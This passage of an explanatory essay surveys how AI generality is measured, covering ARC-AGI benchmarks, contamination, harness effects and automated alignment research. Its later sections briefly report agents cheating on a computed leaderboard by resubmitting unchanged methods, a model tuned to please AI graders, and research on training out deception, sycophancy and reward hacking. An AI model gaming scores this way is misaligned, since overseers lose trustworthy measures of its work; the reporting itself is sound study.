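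"Efficiency" can also refer to how much a system costs to run. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in this kind of efficiency by more than a factor of 1,000, and took this as support for Chollet's approach. But his formula counts only knowledge and experience. A system could learn from two examples and still use a warehouse of computers to do it. Legg and Hutter thought computing resources had no place in a definition of intelligence. They pointed out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller.

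### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter took the alternative of testing skill very widely, and they took it as far as it can go. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and a numerical reward, so it could be a coin-guessing game, a maze or a job. Their formula is

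Υ(π) = Σ over all μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, and Υ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and μ is one of them. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit description gives a weight of about one in a million.

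Simple environments get more weight because an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone predicts 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and predicts 58, but we would think it odd if someone chose it. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average under this weighting, although a contrived environment can always make it do badly.

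Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it has little weight in the measure, and Deep Blue earns hardly any reward in other environments. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation would rank above it, because many environments contain some simple regularity to exploit. Fast learners also rank above slow ones, since an agent misses rewards while it is learning what to do.

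Nobody can use the formula directly as a test, because K cannot be computed in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) proposes a workable substitute. Another drawback for studying human-level generality is that people might not do especially well under this definition. Legg and Hutter noted that much of the brain is specialized for human senses, and they did not know how people would compare with learning programs across all computable environments.

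The larger difference from Chollet's measure is that universal intelligence makes no deduction for what an agent knew at the start. The score also does not depend on how the agent works internally, so a machine that memorized good actions could score well. The weights on environments shrink so quickly with complexity that a finite set of simple environments carries almost all of the total, and a vast but finite table of good actions could score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

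Legg and Hutter count useful knowledge as part of intelligence, while Chollet excludes it. An employer filling a job that will stay the same for years has little reason to exclude it. But someone who wants to know how a system would handle a job nobody prepared it for has to separate what the system can learn from the knowledge it was given.

### A model that solves hard puzzles and fails easy ones

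That separation is hard to make in a large model because its training data is too big for anyone to know what is in it. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoided the problem by training a small model from scratch. The puzzle in the title is the 15-puzzle, in which a player puts numbered tiles in order by sliding them around a four-by-four grid with one empty square.

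Bhatia invented a language of 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a period for "solved". A sentence in this language lists the 16 squares of a scrambled board, then the tile that moves at each step, and finally the period. A conventional algorithm solved a million random boards, and Bhatia trained a GPT, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, only on the resulting sentences. It learned to predict the next token, which in this language means the next move.

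After training, the model solved 99.9 percent of 3,000 new random boards. On 2,996 of them, it made exactly the moves that the teaching algorithm would have made. It solved two of the remaining four by a different route and failed the other two. It could not have memorized the answers, because the training set covered about 0.00001 percent of the puzzle's more than ten trillion arrangements.

Bhatia next gave the model a board that was one move from finished. The model made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck. It did the same with a board that was already solved, where it only had to output a period. It was not guessing, since it gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97 percent.

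The model's accuracy is nearly perfect on well-scrambled boards but falls steeply on easier ones, because the random boards in its training data are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million random boards can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a training set of a million would probably not contain any. Bhatia points out that people, by contrast, do worse on the harder boards.

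A simple lack of data does not fully explain the result, because every one of the million solutions passed through a board that was one move from finished. The model therefore predicted the right last move many times in training, but always after a long run of other moves. It had not learned a rule for choosing a move from the board alone, regardless of how the board came about. A person who could finish the puzzle from any scramble would have such a rule, and we would take the 99.9 percent as proof of it.

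This experiment proves that a model can solve thousands of new problems almost perfectly without having learned the general skill they seem to test. It does not measure how often leading models fail in this way, because they have seen far more varied data. Adding easy boards to the training data would probably fix the failure, but the developer would be supplying the missing skill through more data, as Chollet's first premise describes.

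### Competence, performance and contamination

Linguists separate competence, a speaker's underlying command of a language, from performance, what the speaker manages on a given occasion. People can't follow a sentence that goes on for a week, but Noam Chomsky, whose version of the distinction Block discusses, attributes this to boredom, distraction and limited memory. He holds that the mechanisms for understanding language have no such limit. Someone with more memory and patience could keep following the sentence, but Block's table would run out of entries.

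This gives a rough way to interpret failures. GPT-5 did far better on one memory test when the picture came with a text description, so it had the competence but had trouble with the images. The 15-puzzle model's failure can't be explained by input or output difficulties, because it had the whole board in a familiar format and needed to output only one or two tokens.

High test scores can also mislead, usually because the training data was contaminated with test questions. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes this problem central to her criticism of AI testing in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. The later problems may have been somewhat harder, but having seen the earlier ones in training would explain the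 sharp drop at that date.

Besides contamination, Mitchell argues that a percentage of correct answers doesn't show whether a system would still be right if the question changed slightly. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to arithmetic problems, and every model they tested did substantially worse. One problem mentioned that five of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small. The correct total is 190, but a model that subtracts the small kiwis gets 185. A system may also be right for the wrong reason. A network that classified skin lesions in 2018 had partly learned to look for rulers, because doctors had often photographed malignant lesions next to one.

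Mitchell also objects to giving models tests designed for people. A bar exam's power to predict success as a lawyer depends on the candidate not having memorized thousands of books. She would like AI researchers to borrow the control experiments that psychologists use on babies and animals, who, like language models, can't explain how they reached an answer.

Puzzles with the difficulty removed make a good control of this kind. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered well-known mathematics and logic puzzles until they were trivial. In an invented example, a farmer might need to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat with room for everything. Models that excelled at the original puzzles tended to fail the trivial versions, with mistakes that suggested they had memorized the originals. They could often solve problems that required the same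 logic but were described differently. So contamination can make a model look more competent when the test repeats a familiar question, and less competent when the test only resembles one.

Developers usually guard against contamination by holding some data out of training, but this data can still be very similar to the training data. *Let’s teach an LLM to play a game* (2026), a blog post on testing models with unfamiliar games, argues that most supposedly new tasks are close enough to the training data that a model could succeed by interpolating between known examples. In the 15-puzzle, for example, no test board had appeared in training, but all the test boards were well scrambled, like the boards the model had trained on.

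Mitchell's examples come from older models, and contamination can't explain the strongest results of 2026. The training data could not have included a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture before anyone had found one. The models that settled famous conjectures showed real competence in mathematics. But they had been trained on far more of the mathematical literature than any person has read, so their results are poor evidence of how quickly they would learn a subject with no literature.

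### Whether models have more than knowledge

One reply is that a system can't predict text well without learning about the world the text describes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that a network trained on prediction learns a "world model" that includes people's hopes and motivations. LeCun's opposing view, that text alone will never be enough, goes back to a 2022 essay he wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning, according to The Yale Review.

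The small puzzle model supports a position between these, that an internal model of the world can be real but patchy. On one of Bhatia's examples, it made 88 legal moves in a row on an unfamiliar board, which it could hardly have done without somehow keeping track of the tiles. Prediction had therefore given it something like a model of the puzzle, but that model broke down on boards a six-year-old could manage. Sutskever himself said in the fall of 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

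Language models also do more than store knowledge. They can learn a skill from their context with very little experience, which Chollet's formula rewards, but the skill does not stay in their weights. *Continual-ARC* (2026) makes a related criticism of the ARC tests. Because the tests measure learning once, within a single episode, they don't show whether a system keeps the skill for the next similar task, or whether the experience helps it with related tasks it has never seen.

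Another objection is that people rely on prior knowledge too. In early 2025, the forum post *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* gave several leading models a sliding puzzle and other simple tasks that they failed. A commenter called adamant replied that sliding puzzles may be easy for people only because we have strong expectations about space. We know from thousands of hours of experience that things move through neighboring places and that two objects can't occupy the same spot, whereas the models had learned about two-dimensional layouts from far less data.

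This is a good objection to some tests, particularly visual ones, but it is less persuasive for language. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 20 years would take in about 220 million words. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on 17 trillion tokens, or very roughly 60,000 times as much. This comparison omits a great deal that people get from sight, hearing and evolution, so it doesn't prove that people learn more efficiently overall. But it is a reason to doubt that a model and a person who write equally well learned to do so equally efficiently.

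The most practical objection is that if a model's training covers nearly every case that comes up, few users will care whether it could have learned those cases from 20 examples. The October mathematics results make this more plausible than it once seemed, because they show how much a model can do with broad knowledge and new combinations of known techniques. The sliding-puzzle post expresses certainty that training would fix every failure it describes.

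Coverage depends on which cases come up, however, and the cases that are common in training may not be common in use. The 15-puzzle model is right on 99.9 percent of randomly chosen boards. But people who want help don't choose their boards at random, and someone stuck near the end may need the kind of move the model gets wrong.

In Mitchell's comparison of tasks with jobs, a benchmark task stays fixed, while most jobs require people to see how their tasks fit together and to adapt when something changes. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in The Yale Review, argue that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it resembles complex professional work. Developers can train a model to handle many workplace situations, but for each new one somebody has to notice the gap, collect data and retrain the model. That would rarely be worth doing for one office's unwritten preferences,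 which may change before the next model comes out, so to meet them a system has to learn them while it works.

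## Learning unfamiliar tasks: the evidence from ARC-AGI and games

The three ARC-AGI tests measure a small, controlled version of what a new employee does in an office with unwritten rules. In each test, a person or a model gets an unfamiliar task with very little information and is scored on how well they work out what to do. In early 2025 the tests were some of the best evidence that language models couldn't learn this way. By November 2026 the best model had scored over 95 percent on all three.

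### From grid puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-1 is Chollet's original set of visual puzzles from 2019. A typical puzzle shows three to five before-and-after pairs of colored grids, and the test-taker has to infer the rule that connects them and apply it to a new grid. The test-taker gets two attempts, and every cell must be right. In one puzzle that *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reproduces, the "before" grids contain red line segments, and the "after" grids add cyan diamonds that are symmetrical about each segment. The test-taker sees two examples and then has to draw the diamonds on a new grid.

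GPT-3 scored 0 percent on ARC-AGI in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5 percent in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7 percent, and it reached 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained it on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the format.

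ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format as the original but harder rules, which often take several steps or depend on context. People need about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the original. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each puzzle. The average tester, however, scored only 60 percent. In May 2025 o3 scored 3 percent, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). ARC Prize's *Results* shows that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8 percent by November 2026.

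Both tests give the solver all the information it needs at the start. Someone new to a job also has to decide what to find out. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, therefore replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games without instructions.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The player can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on the grid. The prompt tells the player to win but doesn't explain what the keys do or what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, so the player needs only basic ideas such as objects, gravity and symmetry. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

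*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the hidden rules of one game, BP35. Pressing left moves the player one cell if the way is clear. When gravity points upward, the player rises into any empty cell above. Clicking on a green support removes it. One person thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, but dropped the idea after trying it.

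*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the ARC Prize Foundation tested 486 members of the public at a center in San Francisco. About ten people tried each candidate game, and none had played it before. Half of the attempts lasted less than seven and a half minutes. A game qualified for the benchmark only if at least two people finished every level.

ARC Prize's slogan that "humans score 100%" therefore describes what a group can do. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 342 plays of the 25 public games, and players finished the game in 145 (42 percent). All ten testers who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished BP35. The public games are also the easier ones. ARC Prize tests models on 55 harder "semi-private" games and keeps another 55 fully private for its competition.

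Scores depend on the number of actions as well as on success. ARC Prize had learned from a preview in 2025 that programs could make progress by pressing keys more or less at random. The winning entry completed 18 levels in 255,964 actions, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). To penalize this, the benchmark compares a model with the median player among those who completed the same level. For level l the score is

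S_l = min(1.15, (h_l / a_l)²),

where h_l is the median player's number of actions and a_l is the model's. A model that needs twice as many actions as the median player gets 25 percent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. The formula printed in the paper applies the cap before squaring, but the current rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* set the maximum at 1.15. A model reaches that maximum once it uses about 7 percent fewer actions than the baseline, so greater savings earn nothing extra.

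The score for a game with n levels, of which the model completes the first k, is

E = min[(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × S_n) / (1 + 2 + … + n)].

Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. The first term stops a model from making up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on the others. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first four levels of a six-level game, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the fifth, and fails the sixth. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25)/21, or about 54 percent. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

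The baseline is higher than a typical person's performance because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI estimated from the public gameplay records that the average tester would score 48 percent.

### The rise from under 1 percent

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models, with 0.5 percent. ARC Prize later reviewed 160 runs by two slightly newer models to see what was going wrong, and published the results in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The most common failure was that a model noticed what an action did but never worked out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 discovered within six moves that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two actions to reproduce the target pattern, and it scored zero.

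Sometimes a model cleared a level while misunderstanding the game. Opus cleared the first level of another game in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level depended on what clicks actually did, and Opus never recovered. GPT-5.5, by contrast, often mentioned the right idea but kept switching to others, and it mistook a game about matching symbols for Breakout.

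The launch scores probably also understated what models could learn. *DiG-bench* (2026) converted five of the public games into text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 percent on the official test, cleared every level. It averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people. The conversion was not exact, since some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, and a written description may draw attention to what matters. Even so, a model that couldn't discover rules would have failed in either format. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also concludes that perception, rather than planning, determines scores on the benchmark.

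The table gives the main scores in percent. ARC Prize lists the GPT models by family. The standard-harness scores for November are ARC Prize's figures, as reported by Mowshowitz.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (May 2025) | 3 | — | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 68.8 | 0.5 | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 92.5 | 7.8 | — |
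| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 90.4 | 30.2 | — |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 95.0 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 93.8 | 79 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 95.8 | 70.3 | 100 |

Models took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1 and a little over five months to do well on ARC-AGI-3, though only a few have succeeded on ARC-AGI-3 so far. Skill at the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 evidently doesn't guarantee much skill at the games in ARC-AGI-3. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 and 5.8 percent.

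### What the harness changes

The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores comes from what the harness, the software around the model, lets it retain. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps the notes a model chooses to write but discards the private reasoning behind each move, so any reasoning the model didn't write down is lost.

OpenAI complained about this in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). It found that GPT-5.6 Sol was working out each game from scratch at every move. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced the dropped material with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses these settings in ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that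 its official scores used a standardized approach without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

By September, ARC Prize was reporting both kinds of score. Its second harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps a model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarizes long histories. Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7 percent in the standard harness at the maximum setting, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Carrying information from one move to the next seems to have mattered more than how hard the model thought before each move.

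The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies and for testing whether a model can decide what is worth writing down. The adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. The choice affects which model comes first, since Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness but trails it with the adapter.

The adapter's score seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember their reasoning between moves. ARC Prize would still like a future AGI to succeed in the standard harness. That is reasonable if an AGI has to work under any conditions, but most people would also do badly if they had to forget their reasoning after each move.

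Some of Astra's performance may come from the adapter rather than the model, as can happen with harnesses. In ARC Prize's early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at zero on BP35. Its builders had developed it using other public games, and its strategies suited some games much better than others. The adapter, by contrast, only preserves and summarizes the model's own work, and it helped Astra across a whole set of games that the public hasn't seen.

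Comparing scores from different harnesses makes progress look more abrupt than it was. Many reports set Astra's 99.9 percent beside Sol's 7.8 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these figures came from different harnesses, and acknowledges that its own coverage had made the same comparison. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large gain for two months.

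### Experience, money and energy

In an adapter run that scored 98.6 percent, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and an average of 51.7 percent fewer per level. By the benchmark's measure, it needed about half as much experience as the median successful player.

Only actions that affect the game are counted, so a model can reason for as long as it likes before each one. A person may find it easier to press a key and see what happens. ARC Prize paid its testers a bonus for finishing a game but nothing for finishing it in few actions, so they had little reason to limit how many they used. Some of Astra's advantage may therefore come from reasoning through actions that a person would simply try. This ability is useful when mistakes have serious consequences, but it makes the comparison with people less direct.

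Prior knowledge probably helps too. Liu and colleagues recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public games and compared these recordings with published records of models playing in specialized harnesses. People correctly recognized 4 percent of the rules before seeing them in action, while the models recognized 7 to 11 percent, depending on the system. One model likened a game to peg solitaire, and another likened a different game to Lights Out, an electronic puzzle from the 1990s. People drew such analogies about as often as the models did. Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge as well as experience, so a low action count alone doesn't show that Astra would score well on it.

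People still cost less per game than Astra. Its run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817 and its run that scored 62.7 percent cost $26,098, or about $340 and $475 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game they attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each one they finished.

This comparison somewhat understates the cost of using people, because they often failed. If they finish 42 percent of their games, as they did on the public set, each finished game costs about $35 including the bonus, and Astra's cheaper run cost about ten times as much. The real gap may be smaller, because the semi-private games are harder and people may finish fewer of them. The gap was far wider in late 2024, when the high-compute version of o3 cost about $4,560 for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve one.

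The difference in energy use is probably much larger. ARC Prize assumes that a brain uses 20 watts, so a 90-minute session takes 0.03 kilowatt-hours. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to less than a tenth of a cent per game. There is no matching figure for Astra, because the price of a run also covers chips, buildings and profit. But if 1 percent of the cheaper run's cost went to electricity at the same rate, Astra used about 5,000 times as much energy per game as a brain. An employer would care about this only to the extent that it affected the price.

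### What the result settles

The ARC-AGI-3 scores show that language models can learn new rules without far more trial and error than people need. Before the launch, the ARC Prize Foundation expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing humans from AI, even once models could finish the games. It found instead that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. Any claim that models can't learn unfamiliar rules efficiently now needs to specify which kinds of rules.

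ARC-AGI-3 games are more predictable than an office. The same action in a game always has the same effect, each level has a definite end, and the designers intended people to finish a game within about 20 minutes. A newcomer to an office may not learn for months whether a decision was a good one. ARC Prize says that Astra has made meaningful progress toward generalization, but doesn't claim that it is AGI.

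Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. There is good evidence of similar training for the earlier tests. When ARC Prize gave Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as a grid of numbers, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's color code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt didn't mention it. The evidence for ARC-AGI-3 is weaker. Anthropic did not explain Opus 5's sudden rise to 30.2 percent, and The Decoder suggested targeted data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes.

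Memorized solutions from such training would be of little use, because the designers made the semi-private games different from the public ones and rejected games that were too much alike. But a model could still have practiced on thousands of invented grid games and become good at exploring grid games in general. That would be real learning ability, but over a much narrower range than Chollet's definition of AGI requires.

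### Slay the Spire and Earthborne Rangers

Commercial games provide a check, since nobody designed them to test AI. In Slay the Spire, the player builds a deck of cards and fights through a long series of battles in which the luck of the draw matters. In Epoch AI's benchmark, models play the game by clicking on the screen. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90 percent of runs at the basic difficulty. GPT-6 Astra won 98 percent. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20 percent and Astra 17 percent, while the other models won almost none. Top human players win about 85 percent.

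The game is nearly a decade old, so models' training data includes a great deal of advice about it. Epoch therefore tried the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35 percent of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's, while top players win about 95 percent. Astra plainly wasn't just repeating what it had read about the first game. Top players are also a much stronger comparison group than in ARC-AGI-3, where the comparison was with the median member of the public. They have had far more practice, so we can't tell from these figures how Astra would compare with someone who had just bought the game.

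Epoch's other test comes closer to learning on the job. It uses Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game whose opening section takes an experienced player two to four hours. Models play it repeatedly and can take notes, and only the last few playthroughs count toward the score. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found that scores stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 attempts. The models tried few kinds of deck and kept taking avoidable damage. Even a strategy guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives out of a possible 21.

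This changed within months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 was achieving five more objectives in one setup when it had ten playthroughs instead of two. Other leading models gained two or three. Since Astra's release, leading models have averaged above the median of Epoch's human players and occasionally matched the best player. Only 13 people completed the study, all recruited through the researchers' contacts.

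Astra's first results were even higher because it used one card to bypass much of the game's difficulty, a trick the best human player had also found. Epoch then banned the card to measure broader learning, and Astra's published score comes from a run without the card.

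## Why models are uneven: rewards, data, transfer and memory

The best models can learn an unfamiliar grid game in about half as many moves as the median successful player, but they still produce office work that an employer would send back. This unevenness has four common explanations. Developers can grade some kinds of answers automatically but not others. Training data covers some subjects far better than others. Improvement at one skill may not carry over to other skills. A model's weights stay fixed once people start using it. All four may be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about which failures will go away and what would fix them.

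### Rewards that a program can compute

In his November 2025 essay *Verifiability*, Karpathy argued that ordinary software automates tasks that people can specify, while neural networks automate tasks that people can check. He called a task checkable if a model can restart it and attempt it many times, with an automatic process to score each attempt. Proving a theorem in Lean meets these conditions, but teaching a literature course doesn't, because a term takes months and no program can tell whether the students enjoyed the reading. Karpathy thought that differences in how checkable tasks are explained much of the unevenness in models' abilities.

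In a common form of training with checkable rewards, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and a program gives each attempt x a reward R(x) of 1 or 0. The training program then changes the weights θ in the direction

Σ over attempts x of (R(x) − b) × ∇ log p_θ(x),

where b is the average reward in the group and ∇ log p_θ(x) is the change in the weights that most quickly makes attempt x more probable. Suppose two of eight attempts at a proof succeed. The average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. The update makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely, including any useful habits they contain, such as testing a formula on a small case.

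If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 57 percent chance of at least one success in eight tries, but a model that solves it one time in a thousand has less than a 1 percent chance. This training therefore mostly strengthens what a model can already do occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues allowed models hundreds of tries per problem, and the base models solved more problems than the versions trained with reinforcement learning. They tested open models of that period, and the famous problems that models solved in 2026 make it doubtful that reinforcement learning is generally limited to what the base model can already solve.

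Developers have no program that can recognize a good chart, so they usually rely on a judge, either a person or a second model with a list of criteria. Training then encourages whatever the judge scores highly, including bad work it scores highly by mistake. On the freelance projects, an AI judge passed nearly three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as people did, so training against that judge would have rewarded a lot of unacceptable work. Mowshowitz (2026) describes this sort of problem in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He found that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems and was very good at producing what an AI grader would like, but had great trouble working out what the user wanted.

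If checkable rewards are the main cause of unevenness, models should be strong at tasks that are easy to score automatically and weaker at other tasks in the same field. AI safety research allows this comparison because some of its problems have numerical scores and others depend on expert opinion.

### Safety research with and without a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) describes AI agents that tried to train bad behavior out of small open models. The paper covers ten measurable failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

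For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper, and a monitor model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts. The harness trained the small model for about 30 minutes, a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks, and the score appeared on a shared leaderboard. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's performance and a perfect result the method had closed. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero.

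The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring rule). The top method for each failure also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On jailbreaks, the best AI method closed 67 percent of the gap and the best human idea closed 10 percent.

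The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The AI score is also the best of about 150 attempts per failure, so it includes some luck. A fairer conclusion is that agents can search through methods very effectively when a program scores each one. They didn't need a human idea to start from either, since 30 runs that began with one did about as well as 30 that didn't.

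Agents can still cheat when their score is computed. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge which of two research proposals is better, a part of safety research that has no such score. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the two ratings differed by at least two points. Researchers agree with its labels an estimated 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60 percent of the time, and Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near the 50 percent expected from guessing.

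With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even Fable's score is hard to distinguish from guessing. In November, Sarah Wang (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that two newer models had also scored near chance.

Fable was right on 69 percent of 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different research questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, in which both proposals addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that in such pairs models give too much weight to how closely a proposal answers the question. Training on thousands of exam-like problems could explain this, because answering the exact question is nearly always right in those problems.

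This kind of judgment is hard to train because the researchers themselves disagree. Before they discussed the proposals, and without filtering for confidence, their estimated agreement was only 53 percent. A reward based on such ratings would train the model on contradictory judgments. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable used little text and no web search. The people and Fable might both have done better with more time.

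### A score during training and a score at work

Karpathy's argument is about rewards during training, but the agents in Chen and colleagues' study also received scores while they worked, so they could try 150 methods and keep the best. A model judging a proposal in TASTE had to decide without trying anything. The two studies' results may therefore differ because models, like people, do better with feedback while they work, rather than because training left them with poor judgment.

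*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) provides evidence for this reading. It measures research taste, meaning how well models choose experiments and interpret the results when the research problem is fixed. A second model writes all the code, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. Taste is scored as efficiency, so a researcher who matches an expert's score with half as much computing for experiments has twice the expert's taste. On eight open-ended tasks in AI research, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt, though the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the human experts.

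Models can show good judgment when experiments tell them whether they are on the right track. The measured efficiency of leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months. The difference is probably due to diminishing returns, which would mean that a small gain in the final score can correspond to a large saving in experiments.

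Choosing the problem is a different skill. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist but mostly failed to pick better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found nearly the reverse. The models' proposals matched those of human researchers in broad direction but fell far behind in concrete approach. However, *IdeaTaste* scored proposals by how closely they resembled what the same research communities published the following year, so an excellent approach that nobody took would have scored badly.

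In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) proposes handing more of the measurable work to AI, but notes that people still have to decide which metrics are worth improving. Mistakes in the work that isn't measured can have serious consequences. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Honest errors can go unnoticed when people can't check the work well.

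Checkable rewards can't explain the whole pattern of strengths. Models write and converse well, although no program can score a letter of condolence. In the profiles by Prunty and colleagues, language and social understanding were among the strongest abilities and planning among the weakest, even though a program can easily check whether a plan reaches its goal. A checkable task can also remain a weakness if no developer has chosen it, built the checker and paid for the training.

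### Coverage of the training data

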